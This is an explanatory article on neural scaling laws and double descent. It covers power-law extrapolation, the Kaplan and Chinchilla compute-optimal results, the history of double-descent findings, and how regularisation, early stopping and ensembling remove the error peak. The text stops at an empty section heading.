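# Double descent, sudden jumps in ability, and the difficulty of predicting large AI models from small ones

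## How performance is extrapolated from smaller models

Developers of AI systems usually want to know how well a large neural network will perform before they pay to train it. They train a series of small networks, measure each one, fit a curve to the measurements and extend the curve to the larger size. The prediction needs to be accurate because a large training run costs so much that a developer can typically afford only one, as *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) notes. The method has worked over many orders of magnitude for some measures of performance, but it works badly for others. Error can fall, rise and fall again as a network grows, a pattern called double descent, and scores on tasks such as arithmetic can stay near zero over a range of sizes and then climb abruptly.

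### Parameters, training data and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start at random values. During training, an algorithm runs examples from the training data through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Each round of this process is called a training step. For a language model, the examples are stretches of text divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the right answer is the next token.

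Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates about six operations per parameter per token: two to produce a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about C = 6ND operations. "Scale" can refer to parameters, training data, training steps or compute, so a claim about scale is ambiguous unless it specifies which.

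At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions. With natural logarithms, a model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and a model that always gives it one tenth has a loss of 2.30. Training loss is measured on the training data, and test loss on data that the model did not train on. Test loss is the one that matters for use, because a network with enough parameters can lower its training loss by memorising the examples. The two losses are nearly equal when there is so much text that the model rarely trains on the same passage twice.

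Language models do most of their training by predicting the next token in ordinary text. This phase is called pretraining, and the test loss on such text is the pretraining loss. A downstream task measures a particular ability, such as adding three-digit numbers or answering exam questions, usually as a percentage of correct answers. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that pretraining loss improves smoothly with scale, while scores on individual tasks change less evenly. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide qualitative changes in what a model can do.

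Pretraining loss and task scores are still related. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier evidence that models with the same pretraining data and the same pretraining loss have about the same abilities, whatever their size or design. Developers can use this relationship to compare existing models, but it doesn't let them predict the task score at a loss that no model has yet reached.

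### The power law

The curve that researchers most often fit to test loss has three constants:

L = a + b·x^(−c)

Here L is the test loss and x is the scale, for instance the number of parameters. The constant a is the irreducible loss, which remains however large x becomes. For text it is above zero because nobody can predict every next word. The constant b is the amount by which the loss exceeds a when x equals 1. The exponent c sets how fast this excess shrinks as x grows, with each tenfold increase in x multiplying the excess by 10^(−c).

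Take a = 2, b = 2 and c = 0.1, and measure x in multiples of the smallest model.

| Scale x | Loss L | Excess L − a | log₁₀(L − a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 3.59 | 1.59 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 3.26 | 1.26 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 (predicted) | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last column falls by the same amount at every step. Subtracting a and taking logarithms turns the formula into log(L − a) = log b − c·log x, the equation of a straight line with slope −c. A developer can therefore draw a line through the first three points on logarithmic axes and read off the fourth. Returns diminish steeply, because each halving of the excess requires a thousandfold increase in scale.

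Straight-line extrapolation works only if a, the irreducible loss, is right. Setting a to zero and drawing the line through the losses at 10 and 100 gives a prediction of 2.96 at 1,000, which is nearly correct. At a scale of ten billion, the same line gives 1.52, while the true loss is 2.20 and can never go below 2. Lourie and colleagues found this problem in real data when they fitted the law several times, each time to a separate set of 128 training runs on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near the measured sizes but diverged farther away because the estimates of the irreducible loss varied wildly.

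### Parameters and data together

A developer with a fixed budget has to divide it between a larger model and more text, which calls for a formula in both. Hoffmann and colleagues used

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the irreducible loss, the middle term is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the last term is the penalty for training on only D tokens. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

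Since C = 6ND, more parameters mean fewer tokens at the same compute. The loss is lowest where a small percentage increase in N would reduce it exactly as much as the matching decrease in D would raise it, so the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are about equal, the exponent is about one half, and parameters and data should grow at the same rate.

Kaplan and colleagues had given different advice two years earlier. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and found that the loss followed power laws in parameters, data and compute, which they fitted without an irreducible term. Doubling the parameters, for example, multiplied the loss by about 0.95. They concluded that the best model size grows with compute C as C^0.73, so a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about five times larger on only about twice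 the data. Developers followed this advice and trained most of the largest models of 2020 to 2022 on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent in three ways. Taking the lowest loss that any run reached at each level of compute gave 0.50. Fixing the compute and finding the model size with the lowest loss gave 0.49. Fitting the formula above gave 0.46. To test the result, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, with the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula puts Gopher's loss at 1.99 and Chinchilla's at 1.94, and most of Gopher's excess comes from the data term. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task, and scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a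 set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many developers now go far beyond it to get a small model that is cheap to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, the size of the corrections at each training step, which Kaplan and colleagues had lowered on the same schedule for every run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested that explanation and found that it accounts for little of the difference. The study reproduced the older result, with an exponent of 0.86 on one dataset, and then changed one thing at a time. Counting the operations in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up, the period at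 the start of training when the learning rate climbs from zero, lowered it to 0.60. Small models had needed extra tokens to get through the long warm-up, which made the best model size seem to grow faster than it does. Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run lowered the exponent only to 0.57. Tuning the training settings separately for each model size, without such a schedule, gave 0.52.

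*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) attributes most of the discrepancy between the two studies to how they counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, which make up the table that converts tokens into numbers. This table is a negligible part of a large model, but it makes up half the total in a model with about ten million other parameters. When Pearce and Song applied the Chinchilla formula to Kaplan's range of model sizes and excluded the table, they got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78.

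These explanations differ in emphasis, but both trace the error to the smallest models, whose peculiarities changed the slope of the line used for extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues also attribute the problem to the smallest models, though they studied how to predict loss, not how to divide a compute budget. Their fits depended on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, and how they counted parameters made little difference. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings tried at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 256, they obtained one that still held at 268 million parameters, about eight times the size of the largest model in the fit.

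Even the Chinchilla constants are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a 2024 replication attempt, questioned the original study's confidence intervals. Pearce and Song list corrected constants, with the irreducible loss raised from 1.69 to 1.82 and the exponent from 0.46 to 0.51.

### The U-shaped curve

Statisticians traditionally expected test error to fall at first and then rise as a model grows, rather than keep falling as it would under a power law.

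The argument starts from a thought experiment. Train the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data, and look at its predictions for one new input. Bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth. Variance is the average squared distance of the individual predictions from their own average. Any single prediction misses the truth by its distance from the average plus the average's distance from the truth. Square that sum and average it over the samples, and the cross term vanishes, because deviations from an average cancel out. What remains is

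expected test error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is the randomness in the data that no model could predict.

A straight line fitted to points from a wavy curve has high bias, since it can't follow the waves, and low variance, since a fresh sample barely changes it. A very flexible curve passes through every point, including the noise, so its shape changes with every sample. Suppose that a model with p parameters has squared bias 1/p and variance p/100, and that the noise is 1. The expected error is 2.01 with one parameter, 1.20 with ten and 2.01 with a hundred. The error follows a U-shaped curve because bias falls faster than variance rises up to ten parameters, and more slowly after that. The model underfits to the left of the minimum and overfits to the right. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*,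 describe the search for this "sweet spot" as the classical approach to choosing a model. A corollary found in textbooks was that a model with zero training error will usually do poorly on new data.

The idea of a bias-variance tradeoff goes back at least to 1952, according to *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019), and good evidence supports it in several methods, including polynomial fitting, decision trees and nearest-neighbour prediction. But the equation that splits error into bias and variance does not by itself imply a U-shaped error curve. Variance must also keep growing with model size, and when Neal measured wider and wider neural networks, bias and variance both fell. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that test error in deep image-recognition networks most often kept falling as the networks grew, because bias was usually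 the larger part of the error.

### What an extrapolation assumes

Every forecast of this kind assumes that the rule fitted to the measured points still holds beyond them, which a close fit cannot establish. Kaplan and colleagues saw no deviation from their power laws in their data, yet they showed that the laws could not all continue to hold. At around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, uncertain by about a factor of ten either way, the law for compute would predict a lower loss than the law for data allows. Hoffmann and colleagues found a slight curvature in their results, so a line through the smallest models gave a different forecast from a line through the largest.

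A developer can partly correct for slow drift of that sort by using larger test models, but two other failures are harder to guard against. First, the curve can turn back, so that more scale makes performance worse over some range, as in double descent. The power law cannot represent this because it always falls when b and c are positive. Second, the curve can bend sharply, as scores in arithmetic have done. A place where the slope changes on logarithmic axes is called a break, and later formulas add terms for breaks. In the worked example, suppose that the exponent changed from 0.1 to 0.3 at a scale of 100. The first three losses would still be 4.00, 3.59 and 3.26, and extrapolating from them would still give 3.00 at a scale of 1,000, but the actual loss there would be 2.63.

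## The discovery of double descent, 1989 to 2019

In double descent, test error falls, rises to a peak, and falls again. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, where the model is just able to fit all its training data. Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, gives an example without a neural network. The paper samples the function tanh(10x), which rises smoothly from about −1 to about 1, at 51 evenly spaced points between x = −1 and x = 1. It then fits polynomials of degree 0 to 100 to those points and measures each polynomial's largest error relative to the function.

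The fit improves at first as the degree rises, but then the polynomial starts to swing widely between the points near both ends, and the error grows. At degree 50 the polynomial has 51 coefficients, just enough to pass through all 51 points. Beyond that, infinitely many polynomials pass through them, and the error of the fitted polynomial falls again. Trefethen dates knowledge of the first half of this error curve to 1901, but the second half took much longer to attract attention.

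### Early sightings

*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the effect in machine learning to a 1989 experiment by Vallet, Cailton and Refregier at the French electronics company Thomson-CSF. Their classifier multiplied each input by a weight and added up the results. When it had more weights than training examples, many sets of weights fitted the examples perfectly, and the method chose the set with the smallest sum of squares. In tests on artificial data with varying numbers of training examples, error on new data peaked when the number of examples equalled the number of weights. Their paper, *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, treated the poor performance as a fault and proposed two cures, one of them a two-layer network.

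Physicists then worked out the theory for simple cases. Manfred Opper and colleagues proved in 1990 that, under certain assumptions, very large models of this kind perform better as soon as the ratio of examples to weights moves away from 1. In the mid-1990s, Bos and Opper calculated the error of a similar linear network at every training step in *Dynamics of Training*. With 200 weights and 300 examples, test error fell and then rose during training. Training to completion took longest when the numbers of examples and weights were about equal, but stopping as soon as test error began to rise took only slightly longer there than elsewhere. In 2000, Robert Duin published curves from real data, with the number of input features on the horizontal axis. Loog and colleagues consider them quite similar to the later double-descent curves.

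Belkin and colleagues suggested several reasons why the effect "may have been historically overlooked". Classical statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features, which kept them below the threshold. When they did use richer models, they almost always added regularisation, a penalty on extreme fits, which flattens the peak. People who trained neural networks usually ended training once test error stopped improving, which also hides the peak. The peak is also narrow, so a researcher who tests only a few model sizes can miss it.

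Loog and colleagues object that nobody had overlooked the effect. Their examples show that specialists knew the peak well in linear classifiers. But the physicists often plotted error against the number of examples per weight, which doesn't look like advice about how large to make a model, and Vallet's group wanted to remove the peak rather than build models beyond it. Later writers largely forgot this early work. In December 2019, for example, *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, an explanatory post on the forum LessWrong, credited Belkin and colleagues with discovering the phenomenon.

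### One curve for small and large models

Belkin and colleagues were puzzled that practitioners routinely trained networks to zero training error, against textbook advice, and still got accurate predictions on new data. Their paper, which first appeared in December 2018, described both the U-shaped error curve from textbooks and this modern practice with a single curve, which they named "double descent".

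The cleanest experiments used random Fourier features, a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting values, so that only the second layer needs fitting. Fitting it is ordinary linear regression, which has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on how training happened to go. Belkin and colleagues used 10,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and increased the number of features. Test error traced a U and then shot up to a peak at 10,000 features, one per image, where the classifier had no predictive ability. With more features, the error fell steeply and ended up lower than at the bottom of the U. They found the same shape with small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), pictures of house numbers (SVHN), recorded speech (TIMIT) and newsgroup messages (20-Newsgroups).

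Ordinary networks, in which training adjusts every layer, were harder to study. Below the threshold, the results depended heavily on the random starting weights, and the scatter could hide the curve. Belkin and colleagues addressed this by starting each larger network from the trained weights of the next smaller one. A network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 MNIST images in ten classes, reached its threshold at about 40,000 parameters, the number of images multiplied by the number of classes. By their formula for counting parameters, a network of that size has about 50 hidden units. When they used fresh random weights for every size, the results scattered more, but the peak was still visible.

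They reported similar curves for random forests and boosting, two methods that combine many decision trees. They measured size partly by the number of leaves per tree and partly by the number of trees, and critics later disputed this choice. Loog and colleagues agreed that these findings went significantly beyond the old results on linear classifiers.

Belkin and colleagues placed some networks of the day before the peak. ImageNet, a standard image collection, has about a million examples and a thousand classes, so by their rule a network might need a billion parameters to reach the threshold. Many networks trained on ImageNet were smaller than that, and the classical U still described them better.

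### Modern networks and label noise

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the effect in the kinds of network that practitioners used. They mainly studied ResNet18, an 18-layer network for recognising images. They varied its width, the number of pattern-detecting filters in each layer, up to the standard value of 64 in the first layer. They trained the networks for up to 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They also trained five-layer convolutional networks on the same images, and Transformers, the design behind most language models, on translation from German to English and from English to French.

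Many of the image experiments used label noise. At 15% noise, each training image had a 15% chance of carrying a wrong label, picked at random from the other classes. The wrong labels stayed fixed throughout training, so a network could reach zero training error only by memorising them. With 15% noise on CIFAR-10, as the ResNets widened, test error fell, rose to a peak at the widths where training error approached zero, and then fell again.

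The peak was highest with label noise, and Nakkiran and colleagues offer an informal explanation. At the threshold, effectively only one setting of the parameters fits all the training data, and forcing it to fit wrong labels spoils its predictions everywhere else. In a much larger network, many settings fit the data perfectly, and training tends to find one that still does well on new images despite the wrong labels. One of their experiments supports the idea that networks at the threshold are unusually sensitive to noise. They trained five ResNets, each with its own random set of wrong labels, and found that combining the predictions by vote helped most near the threshold.

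Noise is not necessary, however. Without any added noise, they found a peak in these settings:

- ResNets and five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100
- Transformers on both translation tasks
- five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, when they used the training algorithm Adam and did not alter the images
- ResNets on CIFAR-10 that they trained to resist deliberately distorted images, where the peak appeared in the error on such images

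ResNets trained in the ordinary way on noise-free CIFAR-10 showed only a plateau near the threshold, and this plateau grew into a peak as noise increased. In a blog post about the work, Nakkiran and colleagues warn that the peak is much smaller without noise and "easy to miss".

They regard label noise as a stand-in for any mismatch between the data and what the model can represent. If the wrong labels followed a rule too complex for any network of the given kind to detect, the labels would be perfectly predictable in principle, but training would go exactly as it does with random errors and produce the same peak. Trefethen's polynomials fit this view, since the 51 values contain no noise and the error still peaks.

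### Effective model complexity

The number of parameters alone could not tell Nakkiran and colleagues where the peak would be. Adding label noise moved it towards larger networks. So did data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of the images. Neither changes the number of parameters, but both make the training data harder to fit. They therefore defined a measure that covers the whole training procedure:

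EMC(T) = max { n : E[Error_S(T(S))] ≤ ε }

T is the training procedure, including the network's design, the algorithm and the length of training. S is a random set of n labelled examples, T(S) is the model trained on S, and Error_S is that model's error on the same examples. E is the average over many such sets, and ε is a small tolerance. Effective model complexity, or EMC, is the largest number of training examples the procedure can fit with almost no error. Longer training can raise the EMC, and label noise lowers it.

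Older measures of complexity, such as the VC dimension, depend on the family of models but not on the training procedure or the actual labels, so they can't explain a peak that moves when only the labels change.

Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis compares EMC with the number of training samples, n, and distinguishes three regimes:

- Under-parameterised: EMC is sufficiently smaller than n, and any change that raises it lowers test error.
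- Over-parameterised: EMC is sufficiently larger than n, and again any change that raises it lowers test error.
- Critically parameterised: EMC is about equal to n, and a change that raises it may lower test error or raise it.

On this account the whole rising arm of the textbook U belongs to the critical regime.

In "Deep Double Descent", Nakkiran and colleagues call their hypothesis informal and list its gaps. They have no principled way to choose ε, so they simply used 0.1, and they do not define "sufficiently smaller" or "sufficiently larger" exactly. The width of the critical regime depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they do not fully understand. These gaps make the hypothesis hard to refute, because a defender can explain an unexpected rise in test error by widening the critical regime to include it. The hypothesis is more useful for predicting where a peak will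 be, if there is one. In their experiments, the peak moved with the threshold every time.

### More data

If the peak lies where EMC equals n, then changing n should move it. Nakkiran and colleagues found that extra data lowers the overall curve of test error against model size, as expected. It also shifts the peak to the right, because a larger training set takes a larger model to fit.

For some model sizes, the shift in the peak outweighs the general improvement from more data. The researchers trained Transformers of many sizes on 4,000 samples from the German-to-English set, and again on 4.5 times as many, 18,000. Small and large Transformers did better with more data, but those in a range of intermediate sizes did worse. A Transformer in that range is past the peak with 4,000 samples but near it with 18,000.

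The result was milder for the five-layer networks on CIFAR-10, where training on four times as many images brought no improvement over a range of network sizes. All these comparisons used networks trained to completion. When Nakkiran and colleagues instead stopped each run at the best moment, they found no case in which more data hurt performance.

As their blog post points out, theorists cannot assume that making a network slightly wider or adding one more training sample is always harmless, because in the experiments both changes sometimes made performance worse.

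### Longer training

Since longer training raises EMC, a single large network can pass through all three regimes in one run. Nakkiran and colleagues called this pattern epoch-wise double descent. With 20% label noise on CIFAR-10, the test error of a large ResNet fell, rose as the network began to fit the last of the training data, and then fell again. The test error of a medium-sized network, which could barely fit the data by the end of training, only fell and then rose, so stopping early gave the best result. The test error of a network too small to fit the data kept falling. The peak appeared with three training algorithms and three learning-rate schedules.

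*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) found the same dependence on size in convolutional networks with 20% noise. The peak over training time appeared only in networks wider than 15, the interpolation threshold.

A common rule of thumb is to stop training when test error has not improved for a few epochs. With this form of double descent, the rule ends training after the first descent and before the second, which does harm only if the second descent would have reached a lower test error.

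Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, measured how much noise the effect requires. They trained ResNet18s of four widths on CIFAR-10 with noise levels from 0 to 10%, and averaged ten runs for each combination. Without noise, test error fell steadily at every width. The two narrower networks showed little or no peak at any noise level. The two wider ones showed a small bump at 2.5% noise, about as large as the random jitter in the curve, and a clear peak above that level.

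They also found a second critical noise level. In the network of standard width, the second descent went lower than the first at noise levels between 2.5% and 5%, so stopping early gave a worse model. At 10% the peak was strong, but the first descent went lower, so stopping early gave a better model. The exact levels probably depend on the training set-up, because Nakkiran and colleagues had reported cases at 10% noise in which the final error was lower than the first minimum.

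Stephenson and Lee see two points of tension with the EMC hypothesis. First, EMC passes the number of samples during training whether or not the labels are noisy, so the hypothesis suggests a peak at every noise level. Second, they built a training procedure that passes the threshold without a peak. At each stage, it uses a formula to set the last layer's weights to the values that training that layer forever would produce. They propose instead that the peak comes from informative features that are slow to learn. In their account, the network first picks up the noise in the fast features, and learning the slow ones later reduces the resulting error. *Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (2020) had reached a related conclusion, that different parts of a model overfit at different times, and showed that the peak can occur even in under-parameterised models.

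The missing peak does not strictly contradict the three regimes, because in the critical regime test error "might decrease or increase", but it shows that EMC cannot predict whether a peak over training time will appear. Nakkiran and colleagues' summary of results also supports this. They list several noise-free settings with a peak over model size, but they found no peak over training time in any of the noise-free settings they checked for one.

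### Forecasts from one side of the peak

A forecaster who measures only small models sees one part of the curve. The test errors below are invented, but they follow the shape found in these experiments. Both forecasts extend a straight line on logarithmic axes.

| Width | Test error (%) | Forecast from widths 1 to 4 (%) | Forecast from widths 8 and 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 32.0 | – | – |
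| 4 | 25.6 | – | – |
| 8 | 30.0 | 20.5 | – |
| 16 | 38.0 | 16.4 | – |
| 32 | 28.0 | 13.1 | 48.1 |
| 64 | 22.0 | 10.5 | 61.0 |

A forecaster who has seen only the first descent fits the three points perfectly and predicts an error of 16.4% at width 16, where the true error is 38%. One who has seen only the rising slope expects wider networks to keep getting worse and would probably choose width 4 as the best. That was the textbook conclusion, but it misses the better network at width 64. Someone who tested only widths 1, 4 and 64 would see steady improvement and miss the peak.

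Training error can give some warning of double descent. If it is well above zero but falling towards it as the models grow, the interpolation threshold lies ahead, and test error may rise before it improves. If it is near zero while test error is climbing, a second descent may be close. Neither sign can be used to predict how high the peak will be, which depends on label noise and on when training stops. The warning is most useful for models that train many times on the same examples, as the ResNets did for up to 4,000 epochs. Language models usually see most of their text only once or a few times, so whether they show double descent has to be tested separately.

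## Why test error peaks, and what removes the peak

Linear regression has the same peak as neural networks, and theorists can calculate its error exactly. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the input features, and training picks the p weights that give the smallest total squared error on the n training examples. The interpolation threshold is normally at p = n.

### One fit below the threshold, many above it

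When p is smaller than n, exactly one set of weights has the smallest squared error, unless some features duplicate others. These weights usually miss each training point by a little, so some of the noise averages out. When p = n, one set of weights fits every point exactly, including the noise. When p is larger than n, infinitely many sets do. For example, if the only training example has two features that both equal 1 and a target of 2, the weights (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) all fit it perfectly.

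The minimum-norm solution is the perfect fit whose squared weights have the smallest sum. In this example it is (1, 1), with a sum of 2, compared with 4 for (2, 0) and 34 for (5, −3). Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, ends at this solution if all the weights start at zero, so researchers do not have to impose it. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. Each training step adds a combination of the training examples to the weights, so the final weights are also such a combination, and the minimum-norm solution is the only perfect fit of that form.

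### How the threshold magnifies noise

A made-up data set with two examples shows what goes wrong at p = n. Example A has the features (1, 0, 1) and example B has (1, 0.1, −1). Noise raises B's target by 0.1 and leaves A's unchanged. This shifts the fitted weights by an amount that does not depend on the true targets.

With only the first feature, A and B look identical, so the model fits a value between their targets, and its one weight moves by 0.05. With two features, it has as many weights as examples and must fit both targets exactly. A and B differ by only 0.1 in the second feature, so fitting noise of 0.1 changes the weight on that feature by 1.0. With all three features, A and B are easy to tell apart, and no weight in the minimum-norm solution moves by more than 0.05.

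| Features used | Smallest singular value | Total shift in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.05 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.41 | 0.07 |

The singular values of a data set measure how far its examples extend in each of several perpendicular directions. McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, writes the fitted weights as a sum over these directions. In each term, the noise is divided by that direction's singular value σ, so it adds variance to the weights in proportion to 1/σ². In the example, the largest value of 1/σ is about 14 with two features and 0.7 with one or three.

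McKelvey also shows why the worst case is at the threshold. When p is below n, adding a feature either lowers the smallest singular value or leaves it unchanged. Once p has reached n, adding a feature either raises it or leaves it unchanged. So if 1/σ has a peak, it is at p = n. But there isn't always a peak. Some sets of features, such as certain evenly spaced waves, keep all the singular values equal up to the threshold, so no direction magnifies the noise more than the others.

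*More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) fixes the number of features and increases the number of random examples. When there is one fewer example than there are features, the next example lies almost entirely in directions that the others already cover. The model has to use the small part that is new to fit the new target, including its noise. When there are far fewer examples than features, each new example points mostly in a new direction, and the singular values of the data matrix stay large.

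This is also how more data can increase test error. For Nakkiran's case of 1,000 features and a noise variance of 0.01, the approximate formula gives an excess error (test error minus its noise term) of 0.19 with 900 examples and 1.00 with 990. The extra 90 examples reduce the bias but increase the variance by far more.

### The exact curve

Hastie and colleagues calculated the excess error for very large p and n. Let g be the number of parameters divided by the number of samples, s² the variance of the noise, and r² the signal strength, meaning the sum of the squared true weights. In the simplest case, the features are uncorrelated, they all have variance 1, and the target is a weighted sum of exactly those features plus noise. The excess error of the minimum-norm solution is then

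s²·g/(1 − g) for g below 1

r²·(1 − 1/g) + s²/(g − 1) for g above 1

Below the threshold, all the excess error is variance. Above it, the excess error also includes squared bias, r²·(1 − 1/g), because n examples cover only n of the p directions and the minimum-norm solution gives no weight to the rest. The variance, s²/(g − 1), falls as g grows because the model can spread the same fit over more features, which keeps the weights small.

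With s² = r² = 1, the formulas give the values below. The last column shows the excess error after the best possible regularisation, which the next part of the section explains.

| g | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 10 | 10.09 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.01 | 0.95 |

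The second descent is steep, but it does not reach as low an error as the first. A model that ignores the data and always predicts zero has an excess error of r², which is 1 here. Above the threshold, the error stays above 1 and approaches it as g grows, while any g under 0.5 gives an error below 1. The first descent still reaches a lower error when the signal is stronger. With r² = 5, the error in the second descent falls to 3.47 at a g of about 1.8 and then climbs towards 5, but the error at g = 0.5 is still 1.

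The small models have lower test error because, at every g, the p features already account for everything in the target except the noise. A larger g therefore only adds weights to estimate from the same amount of data. A larger model can do better only if its extra features account for part of the target that the smaller model's features miss.

Hastie and colleagues add this in two ways. In one version, the target also depends on features outside the model, and each added feature captures some of the missing signal. If r² is 5, s² is 1, and the fraction of the signal outside the model is (1 + g)^(−1.5), their formula gives a minimum excess error of about 4.93 below the threshold, near g = 0.1, and a lower minimum of about 4.33 above it, near g = 3.5. The peak is also higher, because the missing signal acts as noise. At g = 0.9, the excess error is 28, compared with 9 when no signal is missing.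 Far beyond the threshold, the error rises again.

In the other version, a few hidden quantities determine the target, and every feature is a noisy measurement of them. Adding features averages out the measurement noise, so the error keeps falling past the threshold and is lowest when g is infinite. This resembles the curves for neural networks more closely.

It is less certain how much of this applies to real networks. A network so wide that training hardly changes its weights behaves like a linear model with fixed random features, so the mathematics applies to it. Most useful networks learn their features during training, and Hastie and colleagues warn that this could significantly change the results.

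### Regularisation, early stopping and ensembling

Ridge regression is the standard form of regularisation for linear models. It adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that training minimises, where λ is a constant. McKelvey's sum over directions stays the same except that σ/(σ² + λ) replaces 1/σ. In the data set with two examples and two features, λ = 0.1 cuts the multiplier for the weak direction from 14 to 0.67, but the one for the strong direction only from 0.71 to 0.67. The penalty also introduces some bias, since the model no longer passes through the training points.

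The last column of the table above shows the effect of the best λ, which is proportional to g·s²/r². The peak is gone, and the error is lower at every g. The error still rises slowly with g because this simple case spreads the same total signal over more weights.

Testing whether bigger models help requires keeping the problem fixed and varying only the model. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, did this by giving the model a random projection of a fixed set of inputs and increasing the number of dimensions it kept. They proved that with the best λ for each model size and number of examples, the expected test error never rises as either one grows. Both results hold for any finite size, provided that the inputs are uncorrelated and normally distributed and the true relationship is linear.

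With the best λ, adding an example never increases the expected excess error. This error is a sum with one term per feature, s²/(σ² + λ), where σ is zero for any direction that the data do not yet reach. A new example can raise singular values but never lower one, so every term shrinks or stays the same. When a direction's singular value rises from zero to a tiny positive number, the error falls slightly with the penalty, whereas without it the direction goes from adding no noise to adding a great deal.

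Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar result in neural networks, which the proof does not cover. They trained five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 for a million steps, varying the strength of the penalty, which is usually called weight decay in neural networks. Networks with little or no penalty showed double descent. With the best penalty at each size, test error fell almost steadily as the networks grew. No single penalty was best at every size, so tuning λ on a small model and keeping it for larger ones may not remove the peak.

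Developers don't know the best λ in advance, but they can estimate it by cross-validation, which means training on part of the data and measuring the error on the rest. Hastie and colleagues proved that for very large regressions with uncorrelated features, this works as well as knowing the best value.

Even with the best penalty, more data can increase the expected test error. Nakkiran and colleagues constructed a problem with one clean feature and one rare, extremely noisy feature, in which adding a second training example raised the expected error from under 8.157 to over 8.179. The noisy feature needs a heavy penalty and the clean one needs a light penalty, but both share a single λ. The increase is tiny and the problem is contrived, but the example shows that the theorem needs some condition on the data.

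Early stopping limits the same weak directions as the penalty, because gradient descent fits the strong directions first. After k steps of size t from a zero start, the multiplier for a direction is [1 − (1 − tσ²)^k]/σ instead of 1/σ. In the two-feature example with t = 0.4, ten steps bring the strong direction's multiplier to its final value of 0.71. The weak direction's multiplier is then only 0.28, and it needs about 1,150 steps to reach nine-tenths of its final value of 14. Stopping well before then keeps most of the magnified noise out of the model. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) lists early stopping among the reasons developers should not expect double descent in practice, and suggests that this may be why scaling studies of language models generally do not show it.

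Ensembling averages the predictions of several trained models, which reduces the variance without changing the singular values. If K models each have variance V, and the correlation between the errors of any two is c, the variance of their average is V·(c + (1 − c)/K). With V = 10 and c = 0.1, averaging eight models reduces the variance to about 2.1. This only helps if the models differ. Linear regressions trained from a zero start on the same data and features all reach the same minimum-norm solution, so averaging them changes nothing. Neural networks differ because each starts from its own random weights.

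The number of networks that must be averaged to remove the peak depends on the label noise. Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, averaged the predicted probabilities of convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. With 20% label noise, averages of 32 or 64 networks had no peak in classification error. When every training label was random, averaging 16 networks made the peak in test loss smaller but did not remove it. Removing the peak this way takes a lot of compute, because ensembling multiplies the training compute by the number of networks.

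### The dispute over the horizontal axis

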